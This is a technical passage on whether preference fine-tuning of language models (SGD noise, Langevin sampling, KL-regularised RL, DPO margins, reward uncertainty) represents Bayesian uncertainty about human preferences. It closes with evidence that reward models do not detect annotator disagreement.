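IVON adds noise to the weights on purpose, but ordinary training is already noisy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, so two runs on the same data follow different paths. With a constant learning rate, the weights approach a minimum of the loss and then keep moving around it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed how to tune SGD so that in the long run the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. If preference fine-tuning behaved this way, its ordinary noise would produce a kind of posterior without any added noise.

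### The long-run distribution

Let $A$ be the curvature matrix of the loss at the minimum, averaged over $N$ examples, and let $C$ be the covariance of the individual examples' gradients. With batches of $S$ examples, the gradient noise has covariance $C/S$. The noise moves the weights away from the minimum and the curvature brings them back. According to Mandt and colleagues, the two effects balance when the weights have a Gaussian distribution whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

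$$\Sigma A + A \Sigma = \frac{\eta}{S}\, C$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a single weight with curvature $a$ and gradient variance $c$, this gives a variance of $\eta c/(2Sa)$. The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same wherever the weights wander, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic in that region. Momentum changes the size of the spread but not its shape.

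The posterior in the same region has covariance $A^{-1}/N$, which shrinks as examples accumulate. The equation for $\Sigma$ doesn't contain $N$ at all, so a developer has to bring it in through the learning rate, as in Ollivier's theorem. For $k$ weights, the single rate that brings the long-run distribution closest to the posterior (in KL divergence) is

$$\eta^* = \frac{2S}{N} \cdot \frac{k}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}$$

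where $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the gradient variances. Ten times as much data calls for a rate ten times smaller.

### Equal spread in every direction

If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's predictions are right, $C$ and $A$ are both equal to the Fisher information. Substituting $C = A$ gives

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2S}\, I$$

so plain SGD spreads equally in every direction, while a posterior is wide where the data contain little information.

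Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, the batch size is 100, and two directions in parameter space have curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The best single learning rate is about 0.04. The table gives the variances at that rate, except for preconditioning, which sets its own step sizes. The last column is for a direction with a prior variance of 1 about which the comparisons give no information.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | No comparisons |
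|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Plain SGD, long run | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Plain SGD, one pass from the minimum | 0.0002 | 0.000015 | 0 |
| SGD with full preconditioning, long run | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Undefined |
| SGD with Langevin noise, long run | 0.0003 | 0.0102 | 1 |

Plain SGD makes the well-determined direction look twice as uncertain as it is, and the poorly determined one about 50 times too certain. The direction without comparisons has no gradient noise, so the weight doesn't fluctuate there. On the opening test, SGD does behave differently after an even split than after no votes, but the difference is the reverse of a posterior's, because the reward gap fluctuates when 100 people have voted and stays fixed when nobody has. Mandt and colleagues exclude the case without noise by assuming noise in every direction, and suggest adding a little artificial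 noise if necessary.

A weight can also take a long time to reach its full spread. It needs roughly $1/(\eta a)$ steps, which is 25 for a curvature of 1 and 2,500 for a curvature of 0.01. One pass through the data is only 100 steps, so a run that started at the minimum and made one pass would have a variance of about 0.000015 in the poorly determined direction, more than 600 times too small.

### Preconditioning and Langevin noise

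One repair is to replace the learning rate with the matrix $(2S/N)\,C^{-1}$. Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run distribution is then exactly the posterior. In the example, the step sizes become 0.02 and 2. This is natural gradient descent with a constant rate, because $C$ equals the Fisher information here. It has the same storage problem as the full Kalman filter, and it is undefined where there are no comparisons, because $C$ then has no inverse.

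Keeping only the diagonal of $C$ loses most of the benefit. In an earlier version of the work, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, measured the KL divergence between the long-run distribution and the posterior for regression models on three datasets. On the hardest, the divergence was 1,001 for plain SGD, 678 with the diagonal and 1.8 with the full matrix. On another, the diagonal made the match worse, raising the divergence from 0.47 to 0.92. (Adam rescales each weight separately too, but because of its square root it would correct only part of the difference.)

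The other repair, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise $\xi_t$ of equal strength in every direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \hat{g}_t + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{N}}\; \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the batch gradient of the average loss, including the prior's contribution. With equal noise everywhere, the weights wander furthest where the curvature is low, as a posterior requires. When $C = A$, the long-run variance for curvature $a$ is

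$$\frac{1}{Na} + \frac{\eta}{2S}$$

which is the posterior variance plus plain SGD's uniform spread. A smaller learning rate reduces the second term but slows everything down. At a rate of 0.002, the excess falls to 0.00001, but the poorly determined direction needs 50,000 steps, or 500 passes through the data. In the direction without comparisons, only the prior's weak pull limits the wandering, and even at a rate of 0.04 the weight needs about 2,500 passes to spread out to the prior variance.

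*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that ordinary SGD would be Langevin sampling, at a temperature set by its noise level, if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. A temperature of 1 would give the posterior. But under the condition $C = A$, the noise is strongest in the steepest directions, so the spread is equal in all directions instead.

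### Langevin fine-tuning of language models

Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, tried this on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, using LoRA and about 5,000 elementary science questions. They first found that the gradient errors had a heavy-tailed distribution, resembling one with infinite variance, and that the average error grew with distance from the final weights. Neither finding fits the assumption of Gaussian noise with constant covariance.

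Their robust version of Langevin sampling therefore limits the influence of extreme gradients. These are the results on the test questions, with predictions averaged over ten draws for the Langevin methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.40% | 7.0 |
| Ordinary training, rescaled outputs | 91.40% | 3.1 |
| Several separately trained models | 91.60% | 5.8 |
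| BLoB | 90.80% | 2.8 |
| Standard Langevin | 86.65% | 4.5 |
| Robust Langevin | 92.05% | 3.0 |

The second row comes from dividing a single model's output scores by one fitted constant. This method uses no distribution over weights, yet its calibration error is almost the same as robust Langevin's. Robust Langevin had a lower log-loss, 0.264 compared with 0.293, so the sampling seems to do more than reduce confidence overall.

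The ten draws may not come from the posterior. Sahin and colleagues prove convergence for a particular step-size rule, but its quantities are hard to specify for a large model, so their experiments instead add noise after each AdamW update. The proof's measure of convergence can also be small even when a sampler gives the wrong weight to widely separated minima.

### Random starts in linear models

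Training runs can also differ because they start from different weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes a result by Matthews and colleagues for linear regression with more weights than data points and no noise in the data. In this setting, drawing the starting weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence gives an exact draw from the posterior.

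An example with two weights shows why. Suppose each has a prior variance of 1 and the only observation is that they sum to 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until the sum is right, so the difference between them never changes. Across many runs, the sum is always 1 and the difference keeps its prior variance of 2. This distribution is the posterior, because the observation contains no information about the difference.

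If no comparison informs a reward gap, the gap would likewise keep its random starting value, and repeated runs would spread out as widely as the prior. But votes are noisy, and after an even split, gradient descent reaches a gap of zero from every start, whether 10 or 10,000 people voted. The spread across runs is zero in both cases, although the posterior is still fairly wide after ten votes.

To fix this, each run needs its own random noise in the data. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) describes one such method, called "sample-then-optimise". The method fits the model to random noise while penalising distance from a random draw from the prior. The solution is a random deviation from the posterior mean. Each further sample requires new random draws and another optimisation.

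*Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) restates the random-start result for a neural network in which only the last layer learns. Such a network is close to a reward model with frozen features, but the result requires squared error, and reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. The result no longer holds when all the layers are trained. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that separately trained networks don't sample from a Gaussian-process posterior (a posterior over functions), even when the networks are infinitely wide. They fix this in the infinite-width limit by adding an untrained random function to each network.

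### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

For practical networks, researchers have had to compare the two distributions by experiment. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 copies of a network for each experiment, from random starts, and stopped each copy once it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a test set. These frequencies correlated closely with estimated posterior probabilities, for Adam as well as plain SGD, on data including handwritten digits and film reviews. The optimiser and batch size made smaller differences.

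The posterior in that comparison excludes any function that gets a training example wrong. This works for digits, which have correct labels. But if two annotators disagree about the same pair of answers, no function agrees with both, and this posterior doesn't exist. The later paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also reports close agreement, for a network with 16,384 units per layer and only the last layer trained. That is nearly the linear case, where theory already predicts a match.

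Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. As noted above, gradient noise is stronger in steeper directions within a low-loss region, so the distribution has the wrong shape. They find a weaker hypothesis more plausible, that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior probability. This would help explain why trained networks generalise well. It is less useful for understanding uncertainty about preferences, because distinguishing well-determined reward gaps from poorly determined ones depends on the distribution's shape within a region.

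Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reject the assumption of a quadratic minimum because the loss in real networks is flat in many directions. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that the long-run distribution is a distorted posterior, concentrated on the regions SGD can easily reach. On a small artificial dataset, correcting for the distortion brought SGD's distribution very close to the posterior, although they chose the strength of the correction partly by how well it fitted. The theory assumes that training reaches a steady state and doesn't fully cover Adam. It also suggests that exploration is slow. In one small language model, the distance the weights travelled grew as about the cube root of the number of steps, so going twice as far took about eight times as many steps.

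### One draw is not a distribution

Preference fine-tuning usually makes one or a few passes through the comparisons, lowers the learning rate $\eta$ towards zero, and saves the final weights. This is too little training for the weights to reach their long-run spread in directions that the data barely constrain. Lowering the learning rate then removes the spread that did develop, because that spread is proportional to $\eta$. The final weights are approximately a point estimate, and their remaining randomness depends little on how many people voted.

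Even if a developer met every condition, so that the final weights really were a draw from the posterior, the saved model would not represent that posterior. If nobody had compared a brief and a thorough answer to some question, the draw might still happen to give the brief one a reward advantage of 0.7. The model would then predict that 67% of people prefer the brief answer. A model trained on thousands of votes, two thirds of them for the brief answer, would make the same prediction. The width of the posterior is the spread of the weights that training could have produced, but the model's behaviour depends only on the weights it did produce. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) shows this formally with a method that learns a distribution over the low-rank matrices. The method reduces to ordinary LoRA when the distribution shrinks to a single point and its remaining noise vanishes.

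Saving weights throughout the run helps only a little. According to Mandt and colleagues, no sampler of this kind can produce more than about one independent draw per pass through the data, so a three-pass run yields at most about three.

Repeated runs can reveal the spread because each one is a separate draw. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) trained the last attention layer of Llama 3 8B on science textbooks in ten parallel noisy runs. They asked the resulting models to complete 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. Epistemic uncertainty, computed from the disagreement between the ten models, separated the two languages with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The total uncertainty of a single model trained with SGD scored 0.80. Samples from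 one long noisy run gave no such improvement, and Duffield and colleagues suggest this is because the run stayed near a single minimum. The ten models fitted the English statements slightly less well than the SGD model, with a loss of 4.40 compared with 4.20.

However, a developer can't measure uncertainty just by repeating an ordinary preference-tuning run and looking at the spread in the results. DPO runs normally all start from the same model, and LoRA's added matrices don't change that model's outputs at first. If no comparison affects the model's answers to a question, every run keeps the starting model's odds and the runs agree completely. In practice, comparisons on other questions may shift those odds by different amounts in different runs. Reward models vary a little more at the start, because developers usually initialize the new output layer at random. Agreement between runs indicates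 evidence only if the runs begin with different guesses about the questions that nobody has answered.

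## What is the Bayesian update in preference fine-tuning about?

A saved language model is a single set of weights, but it defines a probability distribution over answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the ideal result of KL-regularised fine-tuning has the form of a Bayesian posterior, whichever optimiser the developer uses. Whether this posterior represents uncertainty about preferences depends on what it is a distribution over.

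### A posterior over answers

Shift the rewards so that none is above zero, which changes nothing because only differences matter. Then $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that answer $y$ passes some test. Korbak and colleagues write passing as $O = 1$. With the starting model as the prior over answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid O = 1, x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

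This is the exact solution $\pi^*$ that DPO starts from. To see why fine-tuning aims at it, take logarithms and substitute into the fine-tuning objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximising the left-hand side brings $\pi$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$. Fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior in this way is called variational inference.

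In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that an answer is inoffensive. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time. The blunt answer has a 25% chance of being inoffensive, and the polite one is certain to be inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior weights are $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, so the tuned model gives each answer half the time. Drawing answers from the starting model and discarding the offensive ones would produce the same distribution.

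The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. Halving it squares the likelihood, which is the same as counting the evidence twice. A reader's comment under *Interactions with other approaches*, a post by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, suggests that the weak penalties used in practice might resemble seeing each example 50 times. In the formula, that corresponds to lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.02.

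This is a real application of Bayes' rule, but it answers a different question from the one about preferences:

| | KL-regularised fine-tuning | Learning what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Which answer to write | The reward function |
| Prior | The starting model | How plausible each reward function was before the votes |
| Evidence | An imagined event, that the answer passes | The votes |
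| Role of the reward | Known, and sets the likelihood | Unknown |

Korbak and colleagues say they take the reward model as given. Their posterior is therefore a distribution over texts, and it would be equally wide whether the reward model was exactly right or a guess.

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already criticised this construction for that reason. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes an agent with one action worth 1, several worth slightly less than 1, and one worth either +2 or −2 with equal probability. With ten actions, the uncertain action and the one worth 1 each have a 50% chance of being the best, and the other eight have no chance. Weighting actions by their exponentiated average rewards, with $\beta = 1$ and equal prior probabilities, gives the uncertain action about 4% and the eight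 that can't be best about 85% between them. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces these weights with the posterior probability that an action is part of the best course of behaviour. Computing that probability requires a posterior over rewards, which the standard pipeline doesn't have.

### A tie from 1,000 votes and a tie from none

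Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, and the reward gap between them is the log of the ratio of their votes, or zero if there are no votes. The table compares the tuned model with what a Bayesian would conclude from the same votes, starting with a flat prior on the share of people who prefer A.

| Votes for A and B | Standard deviation of the share | Tuned probability of A, $\beta = 1$ | Tuned probability of A, $\beta = 0.1$ | Chance that most people prefer A |
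|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 and 500 | 0.016 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 0.14 | 60% | 98% | 73% |
| 600 and 400 | 0.015 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

As in the opening example, the two ties give the same tuned model, and this holds at every $\beta$. The model's randomness therefore can't show whether a tie comes from 1,000 votes or from none.

The lower rows show that the same thing happens when votes aren't tied. Ten votes and 1,000 votes in the same proportion give the same tuned model, although ten leave real doubt about which answer most people prefer. Changing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the model nearly deterministic without any new evidence. The model's randomness depends on the starting model, the estimated reward gap and $\beta$. The number of votes affects it only by changing the estimated gap.

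### Training that stops early

The equivalence with a posterior holds only once training has converged. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the formal result covers two common substitutes for an explicit KL penalty: early stopping and the limits that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, places on each update. But they suspect the difference matters little in practice. They note that Gao and colleagues, in experiments on over-optimisation, found that an explicit KL penalty gave more proxy reward at the same KL distance but no more gold reward.

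With only two equally likely answers, early stopping is harmless because every point on the way to $\pi^*$ is the exact solution for some larger $\beta$. With more answers, this no longer holds. Suppose two answers have the same reward, but the starting model writes one 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The posterior multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 50 to 1. But if each answer has its own score and training follows the plain policy gradient, the common answer's score initially rises 50 times as fast. Stopping partway would push the ratio above 50 to 1, which no posterior of this form allows.

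Hubinger and colleagues cite mode collapse as a systematic departure from the posterior. In mode collapse, a tuned model keeps producing one kind of high-reward answer and neglects others that may be equally good. A network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, however long it trains. So a tuned model can be too narrow even as a distribution over answers.

### Why reinforcement learning adds no votes

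Each step of Ollivier's filter adds the information from a new observation. During the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes answers and a frozen reward model scores them, so the scores contain no new human judgements.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot add information about its source. Write $r^*$ for people's true reward function, $V$ for their votes, $\hat{r}$ for the fitted reward model and $\hat{\pi}$ for the tuned model. With the starting model fixed,

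$$I(r^*; \hat{\pi}) \leq I(r^*; \hat{r}) \leq I(r^*; V)$$

If a developer trains a reward model on 100 votes and uses it to score 100,000 sampled answers, the evidence about preferences is still 100 votes. A filter that treated every score as a new observation would become far too confident. Developers get new evidence only by collecting more votes, and that evidence affects the language model only after they retrain the reward model and use it for further fine-tuning.

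A natural gradient does appear in this stage, which makes the mistake tempting. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when $\beta$ is large, the tuned parameters are approximately

$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{\dagger}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model's parameter vector and $F^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of a Fisher information matrix. But this $F$ comes from the starting model's own answers. It measures how much a sampled answer tells about the model's parameters, whereas the filter's Fisher matrix measures how much a vote tells about people's preferences. With two equally likely answers and one parameter for the log-odds between them, $F$ is 0.25 whether 1,000 people have voted or none.

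Losing information doesn't necessarily make the final model worse. Swamy and colleagues prove that reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning gives the same model as DPO under idealised conditions, including that the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions. In practice, the two-stage method often works better. Their evidence best supports the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so fitting a reward model first narrows the search to language models that are optimal for some fairly simple reward function. This would work like a better prior, without adding any preference data.

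### DPO's margin is a log-odds

DPO trains directly on votes, so its loss is a likelihood for human evidence. Let $\eta$ be the share of people who prefer A to B, and let $m$ be DPO's reward margin, $g_\theta(A) - g_\theta(B)$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$\eta \log(1 + e^{-m}) + (1 - \eta) \log(1 + e^{m})$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - \eta$, so the minimum is at $m = \log\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)$, the log-odds that a person prefers A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a predictor that can choose any margin for each pair. A 60% majority for A gives a margin of 0.41, and a 90% majority gives 2.2.

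The margin $m$ predicts how people vote between two answers, but the model's own outputs can be far more one-sided than the votes. DPO defines $m$ as $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between the two answers, so fitting a vote share $\eta$ multiplies the starting odds by $\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by about 58. A developer who wants DPO's estimate of how divided people are should therefore compute the margin rather than count how often the model writes each answer.

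Even a correct margin is only a point estimate. It is 0.41 whether the votes split 6 to 4 or 600 to 400.

Preference datasets often have one vote per pair, which makes the observed share 0 or 1. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own parameter, the lowest possible loss requires an infinite margin for every pair, whatever the value of $\beta$. They note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to that limit but can't change it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that unanimous votes from a group have the same effect.

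The margin grows slowly. If training uses a single vote for A, with a free margin that starts at zero and a step size of 1, the margin is about 2.3 after ten steps, which implies a 91% chance that the next person agrees. After 1,000 steps the margin is 6.9 and the chance is 99.9%. Exact updating from a flat prior gives 67% and stays there. Real runs usually stop early, and the next section covers how overconfident the resulting models are.

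Sharing parameters across prompts also limits the margin. Suppose 100 similar prompts have one vote each, and 60 of the votes favor the brief answer. A network that treats the prompts alike will learn a margin of 0.41. A network flexible enough to fit each prompt separately will push 60 margins towards plus infinity and 40 towards minus infinity. The quantity that DPO's margin estimates therefore depends on how finely the network distinguishes prompts, as well as on the votes.

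Fisch and colleagues also conclude that, in the same setting, the loss reaches its minimum once the rejected answers have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. The remaining probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data without increasing the loss.

### When no setting of the model fits the votes

A likelihood gives a meaningful posterior only if some setting of the model describes the data. Wills and colleagues study one way this can fail. Bradley-Terry margins must add up, so if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, no reward function fits all three preferences. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% B to C and 60% C to A, and each pair has equally many votes, the best fit sets every margin to zero. The model then predicts an even split for each pair when the true split is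 60-40, and more data or a larger network would not correct this.

Gopalan and colleagues study failures that occur even when people's votes follow a Bradley-Terry model. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it may be unable to express the true rewards through its probabilities. They prove that DPO then finds the closest rewards the model can express, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data.

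In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, so B is best. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with each answer equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ to make A more likely than C, which also makes B less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

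| | Probability of A | Probability of B (best) | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A against B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |

These figures assume unlimited, error-free votes. Reinforcement learning with accurate rewards would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction, whichever pairs people had compared.

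Here, extra votes on one pair change the value the estimate approaches, whereas in a model that fits they would only make the estimate more precise. Each vote also increases the curvature, so a Gaussian posterior around the parameter trained by DPO would keep narrowing around a model that ranks B last. That posterior would correctly show little uncertainty about which $\theta$ best fits this mix of comparisons, but it would not show whether people prefer B.

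Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training answer an adjustable reward correction, and a penalty keeps these corrections from changing the solution that reinforcement learning would reach. They trained models on UltraFeedback and tested how often each ranked the better answer higher on RewardBench V2, a benchmark for reward models. Relative to the starting model, DPO improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 14% and AuxDPO improved it by 32%. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. AuxDPO improves the estimate but doesn't output a measure of its uncertainty.

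### Averaging over an uncertain reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what would happen if the reward did come with a width. They replace the single score for each answer with a distribution and derive the score that fine-tuning should use instead. One derivation stays within the Bayesian account of Korbak and colleagues. Since the reward is now unknown, the probability of passing the test becomes an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its distribution. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this gives

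$$\tilde{r}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

The other derivation is a worst case. An imagined adversary picks the reward distribution $Q$ that is worst for the model, but pays a price for moving away from the believed distribution $p$:

$$\tilde{r}_{\mathrm{worst}} = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\} = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

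With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the shift is $0.25/1 = 0.25$ in either direction. The next table shows its effect when the starting model is equally likely to write two answers with the same mean reward, where one answer's reward is known exactly and the other's has $s = 0.5$.

| $\beta$ | Shift | Uncertain answer, averaged | Uncertain answer, mean only | Uncertain answer, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
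| 1 | 0.125 | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 96% | 50% | 4% |

The Bayesian average *favours* uncertain answers, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives more weight to the chance of a very high reward than to the chance of a very low one. Tarbouriech and colleagues obtain a bonus of the same form for an agent that is still exploring, where it makes sense because the agent learns what an uncertain action is worth by trying it. With a frozen reward model, nothing is learned from trying an uncertain answer, and the bonus would push the language model towards the answers where the reward model is least reliable. Hahami and colleagues recommend the worst-case version for this reason. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test either formula. For simplicity, they also tie the adversary's penalty to the KL coefficient, but they say that the two could differ.

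Standard fine-tuning uses a single score, so it behaves like the "mean only" column. This can be reasonable, because expected reward is linear in $r$, and a developer maximising it, less the usual KL penalty, needs only the posterior mean and can ignore the width. But in a true posterior mean, the prior has pulled estimates towards ordinary values where data are scarce, and a reward model's score may lack that correction. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 1.25 too high on average, and strong optimisation will favour that answer. Subtracting a variance term is one way to compensate, and a later section covers ways to estimate the variance.

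If A and B are the only answers, the tie from the start of this section stays hidden even with the variance. Their rewards are equally uncertain both before any votes and after an even split, so the two corrections cancel. Adding a third answer, C, shows the difference between no votes and an even split. Suppose all three answers have the same mean reward, the same starting probability and a prior variance of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no votes, the worst-case rule leaves each at 33%. After 100 evenly split votes between A and B, the variance of each of their rewards is 0.51, and the tuned model writes A and B 42% of the time each and C only 16%.

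## Do standard tuned models register disagreement between people?

As with DPO, the best Bradley-Terry prediction for a pair of answers is the share of people who prefer the first one, which is 0.5 when people are evenly split. So an ordinary reward model could in principle register disagreement without any measure of its own uncertainty, by giving small margins to pairs people disagree on and large margins to pairs they agree on. It can learn this only if its training data includes the split votes.

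### Split votes often disappear before training

Many developers collect several votes on each pair and train on the majority's choice. Suppose that, for every question of a certain kind, 60% of people prefer the brief answer. The majority will favour brevity on 65% of the questions with three annotators per question, 68% with five, and about 98% with 101. A model that learns these rates overstates how far people agree, and the error grows with the number of annotators.

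Some developers discard contested pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a preference dataset from the chip company Nvidia, keeps the three most similar ratings of each pair. Ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the sign shows which answer the annotator preferred, become −1, 2 and 3. These are still too far apart, so Nvidia leaves the pair out. It also drops pairs rated −1, −1 and 1, because it regards an average near zero as a low-confidence preference that could add noise. In the opening example, a filter like this would reduce an even split among 100 people to no votes, and no training algorithm could then tell the two cases apart.

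### How often annotators diverge, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual judgements behind two datasets previously available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the difference between an annotator's two scores gives that annotator's preference. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do.

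They then read samples of the diverging pairs and labelled the causes. A pair can have more than one, and these were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
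| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste, so collecting more votes would not remove the disagreement. But in about a fifth of the diverging pairs, the request was ambiguous, and annotators may have had the same standards but guessed differently at what the user meant. Disagreement of this kind reflects uncertainty about intent, which the user could have resolved by answering a question.

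Some of the splits may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences, to weak ones partly created by the task, to choices with no preference behind them. One vote per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The share of diverging pairs is therefore an upper estimate of how often people really want different things from the same request, at least among pairs like these.

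### Reward models are as decisive on divisive pairs as on agreed ones

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's vote as a separate example. For unseen test pairs, the table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it ranked higher, which can't fall below 0.5.

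| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

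On MultiPref, both models gave about the same probabilities to pairs people disagreed on as to pairs they agreed on, and the highest probabilities to pairs where people had strong opposing preferences. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities were only three or four points lower when people disagreed. Both models gave lower probabilities to ties, so their margins seem to reflect indifference better than disagreement.

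A prediction of 0.66 on a diverging pair isn't necessarily wrong, since many of these pairs split three to one. But the model gives nearly the same number to pairs on which nobody dissented.

Training on all the votes does reduce overconfidence. On MultiPref, the majority-label model gave its preferred answer a probability of 76% on average, but that answer matched individual annotators' choices only 66% of the time. For the model trained on all votes, both figures were about 65%. On HelpSteer2, the same change cut the excess confidence from about four percentage points to one. So these reward models can have roughly the right confidence on average and still fail to identify which pairs people disagree about.

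Zhang and colleagues tested that ability directly by treating a small margin as a sign of strong disagreement. They measured how well this identified divisive pairs by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would score 0.5. All four models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

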